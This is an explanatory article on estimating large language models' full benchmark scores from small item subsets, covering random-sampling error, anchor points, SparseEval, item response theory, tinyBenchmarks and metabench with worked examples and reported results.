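# Efficient evaluation of large language models: item selection, anchor points and adaptive testing

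## What a benchmark score is and what a small sample can tell

Efficient evaluation of large language models means estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a small part of it. A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring each answer. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has about 14,000 items. Software engineering benchmarks tend to have far fewer, but a single item can take a model many minutes. Developers use benchmark scores to guide training, and outsiders use them to compare models.

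Write s(m, i) for the score of model m on item i. On many benchmarks this is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, though some give partial credit. The full score of a model is its average over all N items:

S(m) = (s(m, 1) + s(m, 2) + … + s(m, N)) / N

With right-or-wrong scoring, a model's full score is the share of items it gets right. A model with 9,800 right answers out of 14,000 has a full score of 0.70, or 70 percent.

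Running a model on all N items of a benchmark produces a row of N item scores. The rows for many models form a response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. Public leaderboards provide enough results to build large matrices. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) uses, among other data, results for 448 models on the seven benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The models already in the matrix are the source models. A target model is a new one that the tester runs on a subset of only n items, and the problem is to estimate its full score from those results.

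### What makes a full run expensive

Evaluation was expensive even when models gave short answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced *HELM*, a suite of dozens of test scenarios. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) report in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* that evaluating one model with 176 billion parameters on HELM takes 4,200 GPU hours, or 175 days on a single GPU. The HELM team left commercial models out of its prompting experiments because of the cost.

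Models now often write out long reasoning before they answer, and the tester pays for all of it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the same tests at five settings of reasoning effort. The model produced 13.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at the lowest setting and 143.7 million at the highest, about eleven times as many, while its score on the company's index rose from 58 to 66. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the next model in the line, released in November 2026, cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task.

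Agent tasks are expensive for a related reason. An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, calling tools and reading the results, so one item can require many model calls. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of that leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. Costs vary widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists single runs of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, that cost from $7.80 to $2,829.

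Grading a model's answers can cost as much as generating them. When answers are free text and can't be checked against a simple key, testers often pay for other models to judge them. In *MedHELM* (2025), a suite of 35 medical benchmarks, the upper estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was $778.67 to run the items and another $792.21 for the jury of models that scored the answers.

These prices are each for one run, and one run is seldom enough. Bowyer and colleagues describe a researcher who would like to test every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) on dozens of benchmarks. Pythia, a family of models released for the study of training, has 2,464 checkpoints by Hugging Face's count. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of a coding agent over SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, costs several hundred dollars, and that a development cycle can take dozens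 of passes. Agents' results also vary from one attempt to the next, so a careful tester repeats the run. Eight repeats of the $40,000 sweep would cost about $320,000.

### The error of a plain random sample

The obvious way to shorten an evaluation is to run the target model on n randomly drawn items and report the average score. This needs no past results, and its error can be estimated with elementary statistics.

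Suppose the target would get a share p of the N items right. An item drawn at random then has score 1 with probability p and score 0 otherwise. Its mean is p, and since squaring changes neither 0 nor 1, its variance is p − p², which is p(1 − p). If the n draws were independent, their average would have variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which gives the typical size of the miss, is the square root of that:

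SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The draws are not quite independent, because nobody runs the same item twice. Each easy item drawn leaves slightly fewer easy ones in the pool, so any two draws have a small negative covariance, c. Its size comes from looking at what happens when the tester draws everything. The total over all N items is a constant, so its variance is zero. That variance is also the sum of N single variances and N(N − 1) covariances, which gives N·p(1 − p) + N(N − 1)·c = 0, and therefore c = −p(1 − p)/(N − 1). Adding the covariances to the variance of the average of n draws multiplies it by (N − n)/(N − 1), and the standard error becomes

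SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

The second part, the finite-population factor, is close to 1 when the sample is a small fraction of the benchmark and falls to 0 when n = N.

Suppose a benchmark the size of MMLU has N = 14,000 questions, a model answers a fraction p = 0.70 of them correctly, and we sample n = 100 at random. The standard error of the sample score is √(0.21/100) × √(13,900/13,999) = 0.0458 × 0.996, or 4.6 percentage points. The errors are roughly bell-shaped, so about 95 percent of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors, or 9 points, of the full-benchmark score. The average absolute error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error, which is about 3.6 points.

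The size of the benchmark hardly affects the error: a hundred items from a pool of a million would give nearly the same error as a hundred from 14,000. The error depends mainly on the sample size, n, and is inversely proportional to its square root, so halving the error takes four times as many items. With 400 items the standard error is 2.3 points, and with 1,600 it is 1.1. To narrow the 95 percent interval to plus or minus one point, the tester needs about 5,100 items, more than a third of the benchmark.

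A random sample of a hundred items is too small to reliably compare two good models with similar scores. If their scores on the full benchmark are 70 and 73 and each answers its own random hundred items, the weaker model scores higher about three times in ten. Giving both models the same hundred items usually helps, because a sample that happens to be hard lowers both scores, but a three-point gap is still difficult to detect.

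The formula gives the distance to the score from one full run. Models usually answer with some randomness, so a second full run would give slightly different results. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, therefore separate the goal of recovering one particular table of outcomes from the goal of estimating the model's expected accuracy. Even a full run has sampling error as an estimate of expected accuracy.

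### Choosing a subset and estimating from it

Most attempts to beat the random-sample mean fit a scheme that Zhang and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues set out in nearly the same terms:

1. Choose a subset C of n items, with n much smaller than N.
2. Find a function h that turns the target model's scores on C into an estimate of its full score S(m), with the response matrix of the source models as a guide.

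The simplest method is the random-sample mean, where C is a random sample of items, h averages the scores on them, and the response matrix is not used. Other methods fill C with anchor points, each representing a cluster of similar items, or base h on item response theory, which models the test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty.

The response matrix can help because results on different items correlate. Suppose the hundred items drawn happen to be easy, and the source models average 75 percent on them but only 70 percent on the whole benchmark. If the target model scores 80 percent on the same hundred, a tester who has the matrix can see that the sample was about five points too easy and lower the estimate to about 75. This correction works even when the items weren't carefully chosen.

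Correlation can also guide the choice of items. If nearly every source model that solves item 12 also solves item 857, and nearly every model that fails one fails the other, then running both gives little more information than running one. Ling and colleagues say short tests are possible because of this kind of redundancy and because some items barely separate one model from another.

The second step is necessary when the subset is carefully chosen. If a tester keeps only hard items, the plain average on them will be well below the full score. That average may be useful, perhaps more useful than the original score, but it is the score of a new benchmark. Ling and colleagues call this benchmark repair and distinguish it from attempts to recover the original result.

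Both uses of the matrix assume that roughly the same items are hard or easy for the target model as for the source models, an assumption the random-sample mean does not need. In the example above, 80 might be the right score for a new kind of model. Redundancy depends on the models tested as well as on the items, and a table of last year's models shows only how those models behaved. It is also unsettled how much careful item selection helps, since Zhang and colleagues found that it mattered less than the estimate made afterwards.

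### Estimation error and rank correlation

Researchers judge these methods by hiding the full scores of some models, estimating them from the subset, and comparing the two. One measure is estimation error (Zhang and colleagues call it the estimation gap), which is the absolute difference between the estimated and full scores, averaged over the target models. Bowyer and colleagues also report the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight because it squares the differences before averaging.

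The other measure is rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of models in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for a perfect ordering to −1 for a complete reversal. Spearman's ρ has the same range and is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Here are three invented models and two invented methods:

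| | Full score | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 72 | 60 |
| Model B | 71 | 71 | 61 |
| Model C | 72 | 70 | 62 |
| Average estimation error | | 1.3 points | 10 points |
| Kendall's τ | | −1 | 1 |

Method 1's estimates are all within two points of the true scores, but they get every comparison between models wrong. Method 2 underestimates each score by ten points, so it still ranks the models correctly. A developer who only wants to pick the best of three checkpoints should prefer Method 2. Someone who needs to know whether a model scores above 65 should not use it, because it puts all three models below 65 when their true scores are above.

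Rank correlation can also make a method look better than it is when the models in the trial have widely spaced scores. A hundred random items will nearly always correctly order models with full scores of 30, 50, 70 and 90, but that is little evidence that they can order two models a point apart. Ling and colleagues recommend checking reversals among close models separately from the overall correlation. For scores, they recommend reporting bias alongside the average error. In the table, all of Method 2's error is bias, which a tester who knew of it could remove by adding ten points.

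### The growth of the field

In an October 2026 survey, Ling and colleagues cover 119 papers, available by August of that year, on what they call benchmark compression. The survey shows rapid growth in the field since 2024. Eighteen of the papers analyse benchmarks or existing methods, and the other 101 propose ways to cut the cost of evaluation. Ling and colleagues divide those 101 first by whether results from an evaluation in progress can change its later steps.

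In 65 of the surveyed papers, the tester fixes the subset before the main run. Fifty-one of these shorten one benchmark at a time, and 14 shorten several together, sometimes by skipping whole benchmarks and predicting their scores. The survey sorts the 51 by the information used to choose items. Ten use only a sampling rule or the content of the items, 26 use the past results of other models, and 15 use an easily obtained signal from the target model, such as its answers to a short preliminary test. However, for ten of those 15, the survey's catalogue lists human review as the saving, so the target model may still have to answer every item.

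The remaining 36 papers concern adaptive testing, where each answer or batch of answers can change how the evaluation proceeds. Twenty-one are mainly about which item to run next, and 15 about when to stop or which model to declare the winner. Unlike a fixed subset, which a tester can run all at once and give to every model, an adaptive test has to wait for answers between rounds. It may also give two models different sets of items, which makes their results harder to compare directly.

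## Choosing items that stand for many others: anchor points

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) uses the redundancy between items to let one item stand for many. It groups items into clusters on which past models behaved similarly, runs a new model on one item, the anchor point or anchor, from each cluster, and weights each result by the size of its cluster. The paper appeared at a computational linguistics conference in March 2024, and many newer methods use its approach as a baseline.

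### From past results to a weighted score

Vivek and colleagues designed the method for classification tasks, in which a model gives each label in a short list a probability and chooses one. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the correct label. Confidence carries more information than a right-or-wrong score. On an item with two labels, confidences of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as right, but a model at 0.51 nearly chose the wrong label.

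The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every source model on every item and record its confidence p in the right answer.
2. Convert each p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Confidences can't go below 0 or above 1, so two items can follow a straight-line trend only over part of the range. Log-odds have no such limits.
3. For each pair of items, compute the correlation r across the source models. It is 1 when the log-odds on one item rise in a perfect straight line with those on the other. The distance between the two items is 1 − r.
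4. Choose B anchors so that the distances from all items to their nearest anchor add up to as little as possible. Statisticians call this k-medoids clustering. A medoid is the most central member of a cluster, so it is always a real item that a tester can run.
5. Run the target model on the anchors and average its confidences, weighted by cluster size:

score = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + n_B p_B) / N

Here n₁ is the number of items in the first anchor's cluster and p₁ is the target's confidence on that anchor.

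The clustering does not use the wording of the items, and similar wording is a poor guide to which items cluster together. Among six MMLU subjects that Vivek and colleagues examined, high school physics and college physics shared the most vocabulary, yet their questions were often not close neighbours. A college chemistry question was as likely to have a clinical question as its neighbour as another chemistry question.

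### A worked example

This invented benchmark has six items, each with two possible answers, so a confidence above 0.5 means a right answer. Models A to D are the source models and E is the target. In practice, the tester would see only two of the numbers in E's row.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
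| Model B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Model D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Model E | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the confidences directly instead of their log-odds. The source models' confidences on item 1 average 0.5 and deviate from that average by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. On item 2 they average 0.7 and deviate by −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The products of the paired deviations add up to 0.14. The squared deviations add up to 0.20 for item 1 and 0.10 for item 2, so r = 0.14/√(0.20 × 0.10) = 0.99.

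Item 1 also has a correlation of 0.98 with both item 3 and item 4. Items 5 and 6 have a correlation of 0.92 with each other and slightly negative correlations with the other four. Items 1 to 4 therefore form one cluster, and items 5 and 6 form the other. Item 1 is the most central in its cluster, because its distances to the other three add up to only 0.05. Items 5 and 6 are equally central in theirs, so we can take either one, and we choose item 5. Item 1 gets a weight of 4/6 and item 5 a weight of 2/6.

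Model E's score is (4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.4)/6 = 0.60. Its true average confidence over the six items is 0.65.

The whole error comes from the first cluster. Correlation measures how confidence rises and falls from model to model and ignores its level, so item 1 can represent items 2 and 3 even though they are easier for every source model. The source models' weighted scores are also too low, by 2 to 7 points. Because all the errors are in the same direction, the five models stay in the right order, except for a tie between A and B. Vivek and colleagues therefore present the weighted score as a way to rank models, not as an estimate of their accuracy.

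The example also shows why the method uses confidences. With right-or-wrong scoring, the two anchors would put model E's accuracy at 4/6, or 67 percent, which happens to be exactly right. But if its confidence on item 1 fell to 0.45, that estimate would drop to zero, while its true accuracy would drop only to 50 percent. The confidence-weighted score would fall only from 0.60 to 0.43.

### Predicting the items that were not run

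Vivek and colleagues' second technique, the Anchor Point Predictor, corrects for differences in level. For each item outside the subset, it takes the most closely related anchor and fits a straight line through the source models' results on the two items. It then uses this line to predict the target model's result on the other item from its result on the anchor. The original method works in log-odds and converts the prediction back to a probability.

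In the example, again without log-odds, the line for item 2 is 0.35 + 0.7 × (confidence on item 1), which gives 0.84 for model E. The lines for items 3, 4 and 6 give 0.83, 0.67 and 0.36. Averaging these four predictions with the two measured confidences gives 0.63, much closer to the true 0.65.

The predictor estimates a result for every item, so it can also indicate which parts of a benchmark a model is likely to fail. However, it relies on a stronger assumption, that the target model follows the same linear relationships between items as the source models. The weighted score only needs the items in a cluster to rise and fall together. Vivek and colleagues suspect that this is why the predictor ranked models less reliably than the weighted score.

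### The original experiment

Vivek and colleagues tested both techniques on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks. The tasks include judging whether a film review is favourable, whether two questions are duplicates, and whether one sentence follows from another. The evaluation sets had between 277 and 6,000 items.

The experiment used 87 combinations of model and prompt. Twenty-seven were BERT-type models, small language models that the team trained further on each task. The other 60 each paired a general text-generating model with one of three wordings of the question. The best known of these general models were OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the results come from systems several generations old.

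In each of 100 runs, the team drew 10 of the 87 combinations at random as source models and ranked the other 77 using between 1 and 30 anchors. Averaged over those subset sizes and the six tasks, Kendall's τ was 0.61 for the weighted score, 0.57 for the predictor and 0.53 for randomly chosen items. The weighted score thus ordered about 81 percent of model pairs correctly, compared with about 76 percent for random items, a modest but consistent gain. When the team repeated the test within each family of models, the weighted score beat random items in 29 of 30 settings.

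Very small subsets could work well. On the film reviews, three anchors gave a τ of 0.68 against the full set of 872 items, which means they identified the better of two randomly chosen models 84 percent of the time. With three randomly chosen items, the figure was 67 percent. One anchor was a plainly favourable review representing 47 percent of the set, and another was an unfavourable review representing 48 percent. The third, a favourable review that models found difficult, represented the remaining 5 percent.

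The advantage shrank as subsets grew. In 19 of the 30 settings, random selection caught up before 100 items, and in five of those it then overtook the weighted score. One reason is that confidence, even averaged over every item, does not rank models exactly as accuracy does. This limits how well the weighted score can perform, however many anchors are used.

On individual items, the predictor with ten anchors matched the target's chosen label 80 percent of the time. A cruder method reached 79 percent by running the target on ten random items, finding the source model with the most similar answers, and copying that model's answers for the remaining items.

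Both methods worked because the models differed in only a few ways. For each task, Vivek and colleagues could reproduce all the confidences of the 87 combinations from two to seven underlying patterns, with an average error of 0.1 or less.

### Anchors from right and wrong answers

Testers often can't obtain the confidences that Anchor Points uses. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, adapted the method to binary scores because companies often don't release the probabilities of their closed models. Free-text answers and agent tasks also have no fixed list of labels to which a model could assign probabilities.

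*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) chooses anchor points using correctness instead of confidence. The k-means algorithm groups items whose columns in the response matrix are close together, and the tester runs the item nearest the centre of each group. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses this version as a baseline, along with one that clusters items by their item response theory parameters.

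The squared distance between two such columns is the number of source models that solved one item and failed the other. An easy item and a hard one are therefore far apart, even if the same models do relatively well on both. If all the items in each cluster had identical columns, the weighted average would equal every source model's full score, so it is reasonable to treat the average as an estimate of that score, as later studies do.

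### Where the assumption fails

All these versions assume that items with similar results across the source models will also have similar results for the target model. With few source models, some items match by chance. If five independent models each have an even chance of solving any item, the chance that their results match on two unrelated items is 1 in 2⁵, or 1 in 32. In a benchmark of 14,000 such items, each item would match about 437 others by chance. Ten source models would cut that to about 14, and thirty would leave practically none. Closely related models help less than these figures suggest, because when a model gets the same result on two items, a near-copy of it usually does too.

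Confidences make exact matches less likely, but they don't remove the problem. Vivek and colleagues ran a test on MMLU with only seven source models and seven targets. The weighted score still beat random items on five of six subjects. The exception was Global Facts, where the weighted score had an average τ of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for random items. The questions in that subject are about obscure figures, such as the share of American teenagers who reported being bullied, and whether a model knows one figure is a poor guide to whether it knows another.

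A narrow set of source models also causes problems. For example, trends among the BERT models transferred poorly to the prompted models. Vivek and colleagues recommend drawing source models from several families, but say they have no theory of how to choose them.

Even a broad set of source models can give poor predictions for a particular target model. With 60 source models and 30 anchors, the predictor matched 92 percent of Falcon-7B's labels for the film reviews. With 60 source models on the duplicate-question task, it matched only 54 percent of the labels from OpenAI's text-curie-001, little better than guessing. The successes and failures of text-curie-001 were scattered across the clusters.

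*tinyBenchmarks* warns that clustering can also be unreliable for specialised models. Suppose a cluster contains both law and biology questions, because general-purpose models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. A model trained mainly on law will get an estimated score that is too low if the anchor is a biology question, and too high if it is a law question.

The clustering may also leave unusual items without an anchor, because a group that makes up 1 percent of a benchmark adds little to the total distance. In the film reviews, Vivek and colleagues found a small group of items that the anchors represented badly whatever the random seed or the size of the subset.

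The anchors can change from one run to the next because k-means usually starts from random positions, and a benchmark with many near-duplicates has many almost equally good subsets. Bowyer and colleagues found that these subsets can give different estimates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they ran the method with five random seeds, each with its own split of the models. The estimates fell into two bands, depending on which anchors the split had produced. Even on the source models, the root-mean-square error was 8.1 points, twice that of random sampling. The team got better estimates from the same kind of anchors by replacing the cluster weights with a fitted regression.

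### SparseEval: learning the anchors and their weights

Cluster weights reflect only how many items resemble each anchor. The tester already knows the source models' full scores, but nothing in the procedure checks whether the weighted average comes close to them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SparseEval*, use those scores to choose the anchors as well as to combine their results. They start with anchors from k-means or from a random draw, whichever does better on a validation set, and then repeat four steps ten times:

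1. Train a small neural network to predict a model's full score from its results on the anchors. The training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that reduces the error on the source models.
2. For each source model m, record the residual e(m), the predicted score minus the true one.
3. Rate every item i outside the subset by the absolute value of s(1, i)e(1) + s(2, i)e(2) + … + s(M, i)e(M), where M is the number of source models and s is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The total is large when the models that solve item i are mostly ones that the network overestimates, or mostly ones that it underestimates. Such an item can help to correct the network's errors.
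4. Rate every anchor by how strongly the prediction error responds to small changes in its results. Replace the lowest-rated anchor with the highest-rated item from outside.

A final network trained on the resulting anchors makes the estimates. Each round swaps one item, so ten rounds can replace half of a 20-item subset but only a tenth of a 100-item subset.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested SparseEval on six benchmarks with results for about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, keeping 200 of the models for validation and testing. They also trained the same kind of network on randomly chosen items. The average estimation errors over the six benchmarks, in percentage points, were:

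| | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Random items with a trained network | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| SparseEval | 2.0 | 1.1 |

With 100 items, SparseEval's error ranged from 0.8 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, to 1.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Kendall's τ was between 0.90 and 0.94. Most of the improvement over Anchor Points comes from the trained network. Choosing the items carefully reduces the error by another 0.8 points with 20 items, but by only about 0.2 with 100.

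Oddly, the error of Anchor Points rises as items are added. On MMLU, it jumped from 2.0 points with 80 anchors to 7.9 with 100. Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that clustering is far from sufficient without better weights. The sudden jump could also come from an unlucky set of anchors, like those behind the two bands that Bowyer and colleagues saw.

A random split of a public leaderboard is a fairly easy test, since many of its models are variants of the same few base models and a target model is likely to have close relatives among the source models. Zhang, Guo and colleagues therefore also removed the DeepSeek family from the training data and estimated the scores of 13 DeepSeek models. The average error was 2.1 points and the largest was 4.6. The average error was similar for the seven coding and mathematics models (2.2 points) and the six general ones (1.9 points).

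SparseEval's main drawback, which its developers acknowledge, is that gradient descent needs many past results. On HellaSwag, the error stayed below one point with a fifth of the training data, but that fifth still included nearly a thousand models. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Almost Enough?* that SparseEval and Anchor Points both had larger average errors than plain random sampling when given only five source models.

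## Modelling difficulty and ability: item response theory and fixed short tests

Anchor-point methods describe an item by all its past results. Item response theory (IRT) instead uses a few numbers, such as the item's difficulty, and gives each model an ability on the same scale as difficulty. A formula uses these values to calculate the probability that the model solves the item, even if the tester never runs the model on it.

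IRT comes from human exams, and test developers use it for the SAT and the GRE. *tinyBenchmarks* credits Lalor and colleagues with proposing it for language models in 2016. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied it to AI by treating a task, such as a video game, as an item and an AI system as the test-taker. By 2021, Vania and colleagues were using it to find benchmarks that no longer distinguished between models.

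### From one parameter to two

The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model. Each item has a difficulty b, each test-taker has an ability θ (theta), and only the gap between them matters:

P(correct) = logistic(θ − b), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50 percent. It is 73 percent when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88 percent at two units and 95 percent at three. It is 27 percent when ability is one unit lower.

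The Rasch model assumes that success rises equally sharply with ability on every item. The two-parameter model gives each item its own discrimination, a:

P(correct) = logistic(a(θ − b))

Here are the chances of success on three invented items for models of four abilities:

| | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1: a = 1, b = 0 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Item 2: a = 1, b = 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
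| Item 3: a = 2, b = 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Raising the difficulty from 0 to 1 moves the whole curve one unit to the right. Raising the discrimination makes the curve steeper around the same midpoint, so item 3 separates a model at −1 from a model at 1 much better than item 1 does. But item 3 is worse at separating two models well above its difficulty, because both almost always solve it.

Two further parameters set a floor and a ceiling. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use the four-parameter version:

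P(correct) = c + (d − c) × logistic(a(θ − b))

The guessing rate c is the chance that a very weak model answers the question correctly, which would be about 25 percent with four options. The feasibility d is the chance that a very strong model answers correctly, which may be below 100 percent if the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

The ability scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Software therefore usually assumes that the source models have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a different set of source models, the same target model would get a different ability estimate. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a tutorial for language researchers, lists this among the limits of the approach.

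### Calibrating items and estimating ability

At the start, the tester has only the response matrix and knows neither the abilities nor the item parameters. For any guess at both, the formula gives a probability for every entry: P for a right answer and 1 − P for a wrong one. Multiplying these together gives the likelihood, and calibration looks for the item parameters that make it as large as possible. The standard method, marginal maximum likelihood, averages over each source model's possible abilities instead of settling on one:

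1. Start with rough item parameters.
2. For each source model, work out from its answers how probable each possible ability is.
3. Adjust each item's parameters to fit the answers as well as possible, given those abilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the parameters stop changing.

An item that every source model solves has no best-fitting difficulty, because a lower value always fits slightly better. Testers either drop such items or keep the estimate finite by adding a prior, an assumption about which difficulty values are plausible.

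To score a target model, the tester keeps the item parameters fixed and finds the ability that makes the model's answers most likely. Under the Rasch model, this is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. Suppose the target model answers three items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and gets the first two right. At θ = 0.80, its chances of answering correctly are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2, so its estimated ability is 0.80.

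It would have got the same estimate by solving any other two of the three. So under the Rasch model, models that run the same items rank the same by ability as by number of correct answers. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found identical rankings on Civil Comments, one of HELM's datasets, with a correlation of 0.99 between ability and average score.

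In the two-parameter model, two models with the same accuracy can get different abilities, because each right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. For example, if two items have difficulty 0 but discriminations of 2 and 0.5, a model that solves only the first gets an ability of 0.86, and a model that solves only the second gets −0.86, though both have half the answers right. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluations mean by capability, warns that readers can misinterpret results if testers don't say which of the two quantities they are reporting.

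### tinyBenchmarks: clusters of item parameters and two estimates

A single ability cannot describe a model that is good at law and bad at biology. *tinyBenchmarks* therefore gives each model several abilities, and each item a loading α for every one of them:

P(correct) = logistic(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … − β)

With one ability, this reduces to the two-parameter model, with α = a and β = ab. Suppose a law question has loadings of 2 and 0, a biology question has loadings of 0 and 2, and β is 0 for both. A general-purpose model with abilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a 73 percent chance of answering each question correctly. A law specialist with abilities of 1 and −1 has an 88 percent chance on the law question and a 12 percent chance on the biology question.

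If an item loads on both abilities, high ability in one can make up for low ability in the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls such abilities compensatory and gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. Because the formula allows this compensation, it fits poorly when an item needs both skills at once.

The method has four steps:

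1. Calibrate the items on the source models with 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities, and keep the number that best predicts held-out answers. For items with partial credit, first convert the scores to right or wrong, with a cut-off that leaves the average score about the same.
2. Describe each item by its loadings and its β, at most 16 numbers, and group the items by k-means. Take the anchors and their weights from these clusters in the usual way.
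3. Run the target on the anchors and estimate its abilities from the answers. Answers from several benchmarks can be pooled here.
4. Estimate the full score.

Clustering on so few numbers, instead of one result per source model, is meant to make chance matches between items less of a problem.

The first estimate of the full score is p-IRT (performance-IRT). It uses the real answers where they exist and the predicted probabilities everywhere else:

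p-IRT = (right answers on the subset + sum of P over all other items) / N

Suppose the three items in the Rasch example above come from a benchmark of ten, and the other seven have difficulties −2, −2, −1, −1, −1, 0 and 0. At an ability of 0.80, the target's chances of answering those seven correctly add up to 5.84. The p-IRT estimate is (2 + 5.84)/10, or 78 percent. The plain average on the subset is lower, at 67 percent, because the three items are harder than the rest.

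With 100 items out of 14,000, more than 99 percent of the sum consists of predictions. If the IRT formula describes the target badly, the error does not go away as the subset grows to a few hundred items. p-IRT also ignores the anchors' weights. The second estimate, gp-IRT (generalised p-IRT), therefore blends it with the weighted anchor score:

gp-IRT = λ × (weighted anchor score) + (1 − λ) × p-IRT

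To choose λ, *tinyBenchmarks* makes two simplifications: the anchor score has a variance v but no bias, and p-IRT has a bias B but no variance. The expected squared error of the blend is then λ²v + (1 − λ)²B², which is smallest when

λ = B²/(v + B²)

To estimate B, the method splits the source models into two groups and calibrates on the first. It then fits the second group's abilities from half the items, predicts their scores on the other half, and uses the average absolute error as B. For a random subset, v is the average variance of the item scores divided by n. For anchors, the method divides this value by 4 by default, which assumes that anchors halve the standard error.

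With an item variance of 0.21 and a B of 3 points, λ is 0.34 for 30 anchors and 0.63 for 100, so the real answers get more weight as the number of anchors grows.

The main test used 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, three quarters of them as source models and the rest as targets. With 100 MMLU items, the average estimation error was under 2 points. A plain random sample of the same size would have an average error of about 3.6 points for a model with a full score of 70 percent. In a random split of the models, only one of 99 targets had an error above 4 points, and its score was extremely low. About 100 items per dataset also gave errors of around 2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a smaller version of HELM, though the data covered only 100 and 30 models, respectively.

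*tinyBenchmarks* also tested its methods on 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance. Anchors chosen from right and wrong answers did clearly worse on these than on ordinary models, while anchors chosen from item parameters did only slightly worse. The gp-IRT blend always matched or improved on the weighted anchor score alone.

### metabench: six benchmarks in 858 items

In *tinyBenchmarks*, each item may have 16 parameters, estimated from the right or wrong answers of about 300 source models. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) doubt that so many abilities can be fitted to so few models. In *metabench*, they instead used one ability per benchmark and far more models. Their data covered 6,875 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, of which 5,055 had been tested on all six of its benchmarks, which total more than 28,600 items.

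The reduction has five steps:

1. Drop items that more than 95 percent of the models solve, that hardly vary between models, or that have no correlation with the total score. This removes over 40 percent of HellaSwag.
2. For each benchmark, draw 10,000 random subsets of 350 items and keep the one that best predicts the full scores of a separate group of models.
3. Calibrate those 350 items with two-, three- and four-parameter models.
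4. Divide the ability range into bins, and in each bin keep the item with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much one answer narrows the estimate of ability at that level.
5. Fit a smooth curve that converts the ability estimate and the score on the subset into the full score.

The bins in step 4 spread the items over the whole range of abilities. Without them, the selected items could be mostly informative about average models, with few that measure the strongest and weakest models well.

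The table shows how well the result worked on models held out from every step. Errors are root-mean-square, in percentage points. The last column gives the lowest test error among 10,000 random subsets of the same size, each with its own fitted curve.

| | Original items | Items kept | Error from the benchmark's own items | Error from all six subsets | Best random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
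| ARC | 1,172 | 145 | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 237 | 1.78 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| HellaSwag | 10,052 | 93 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 96 | 1.74 | 1.43 | 1.91 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 154 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 133 | 1.66 | 1.20 | 1.89 |
| Average of the six scores | | 858 | | 0.58 | 0.80 |

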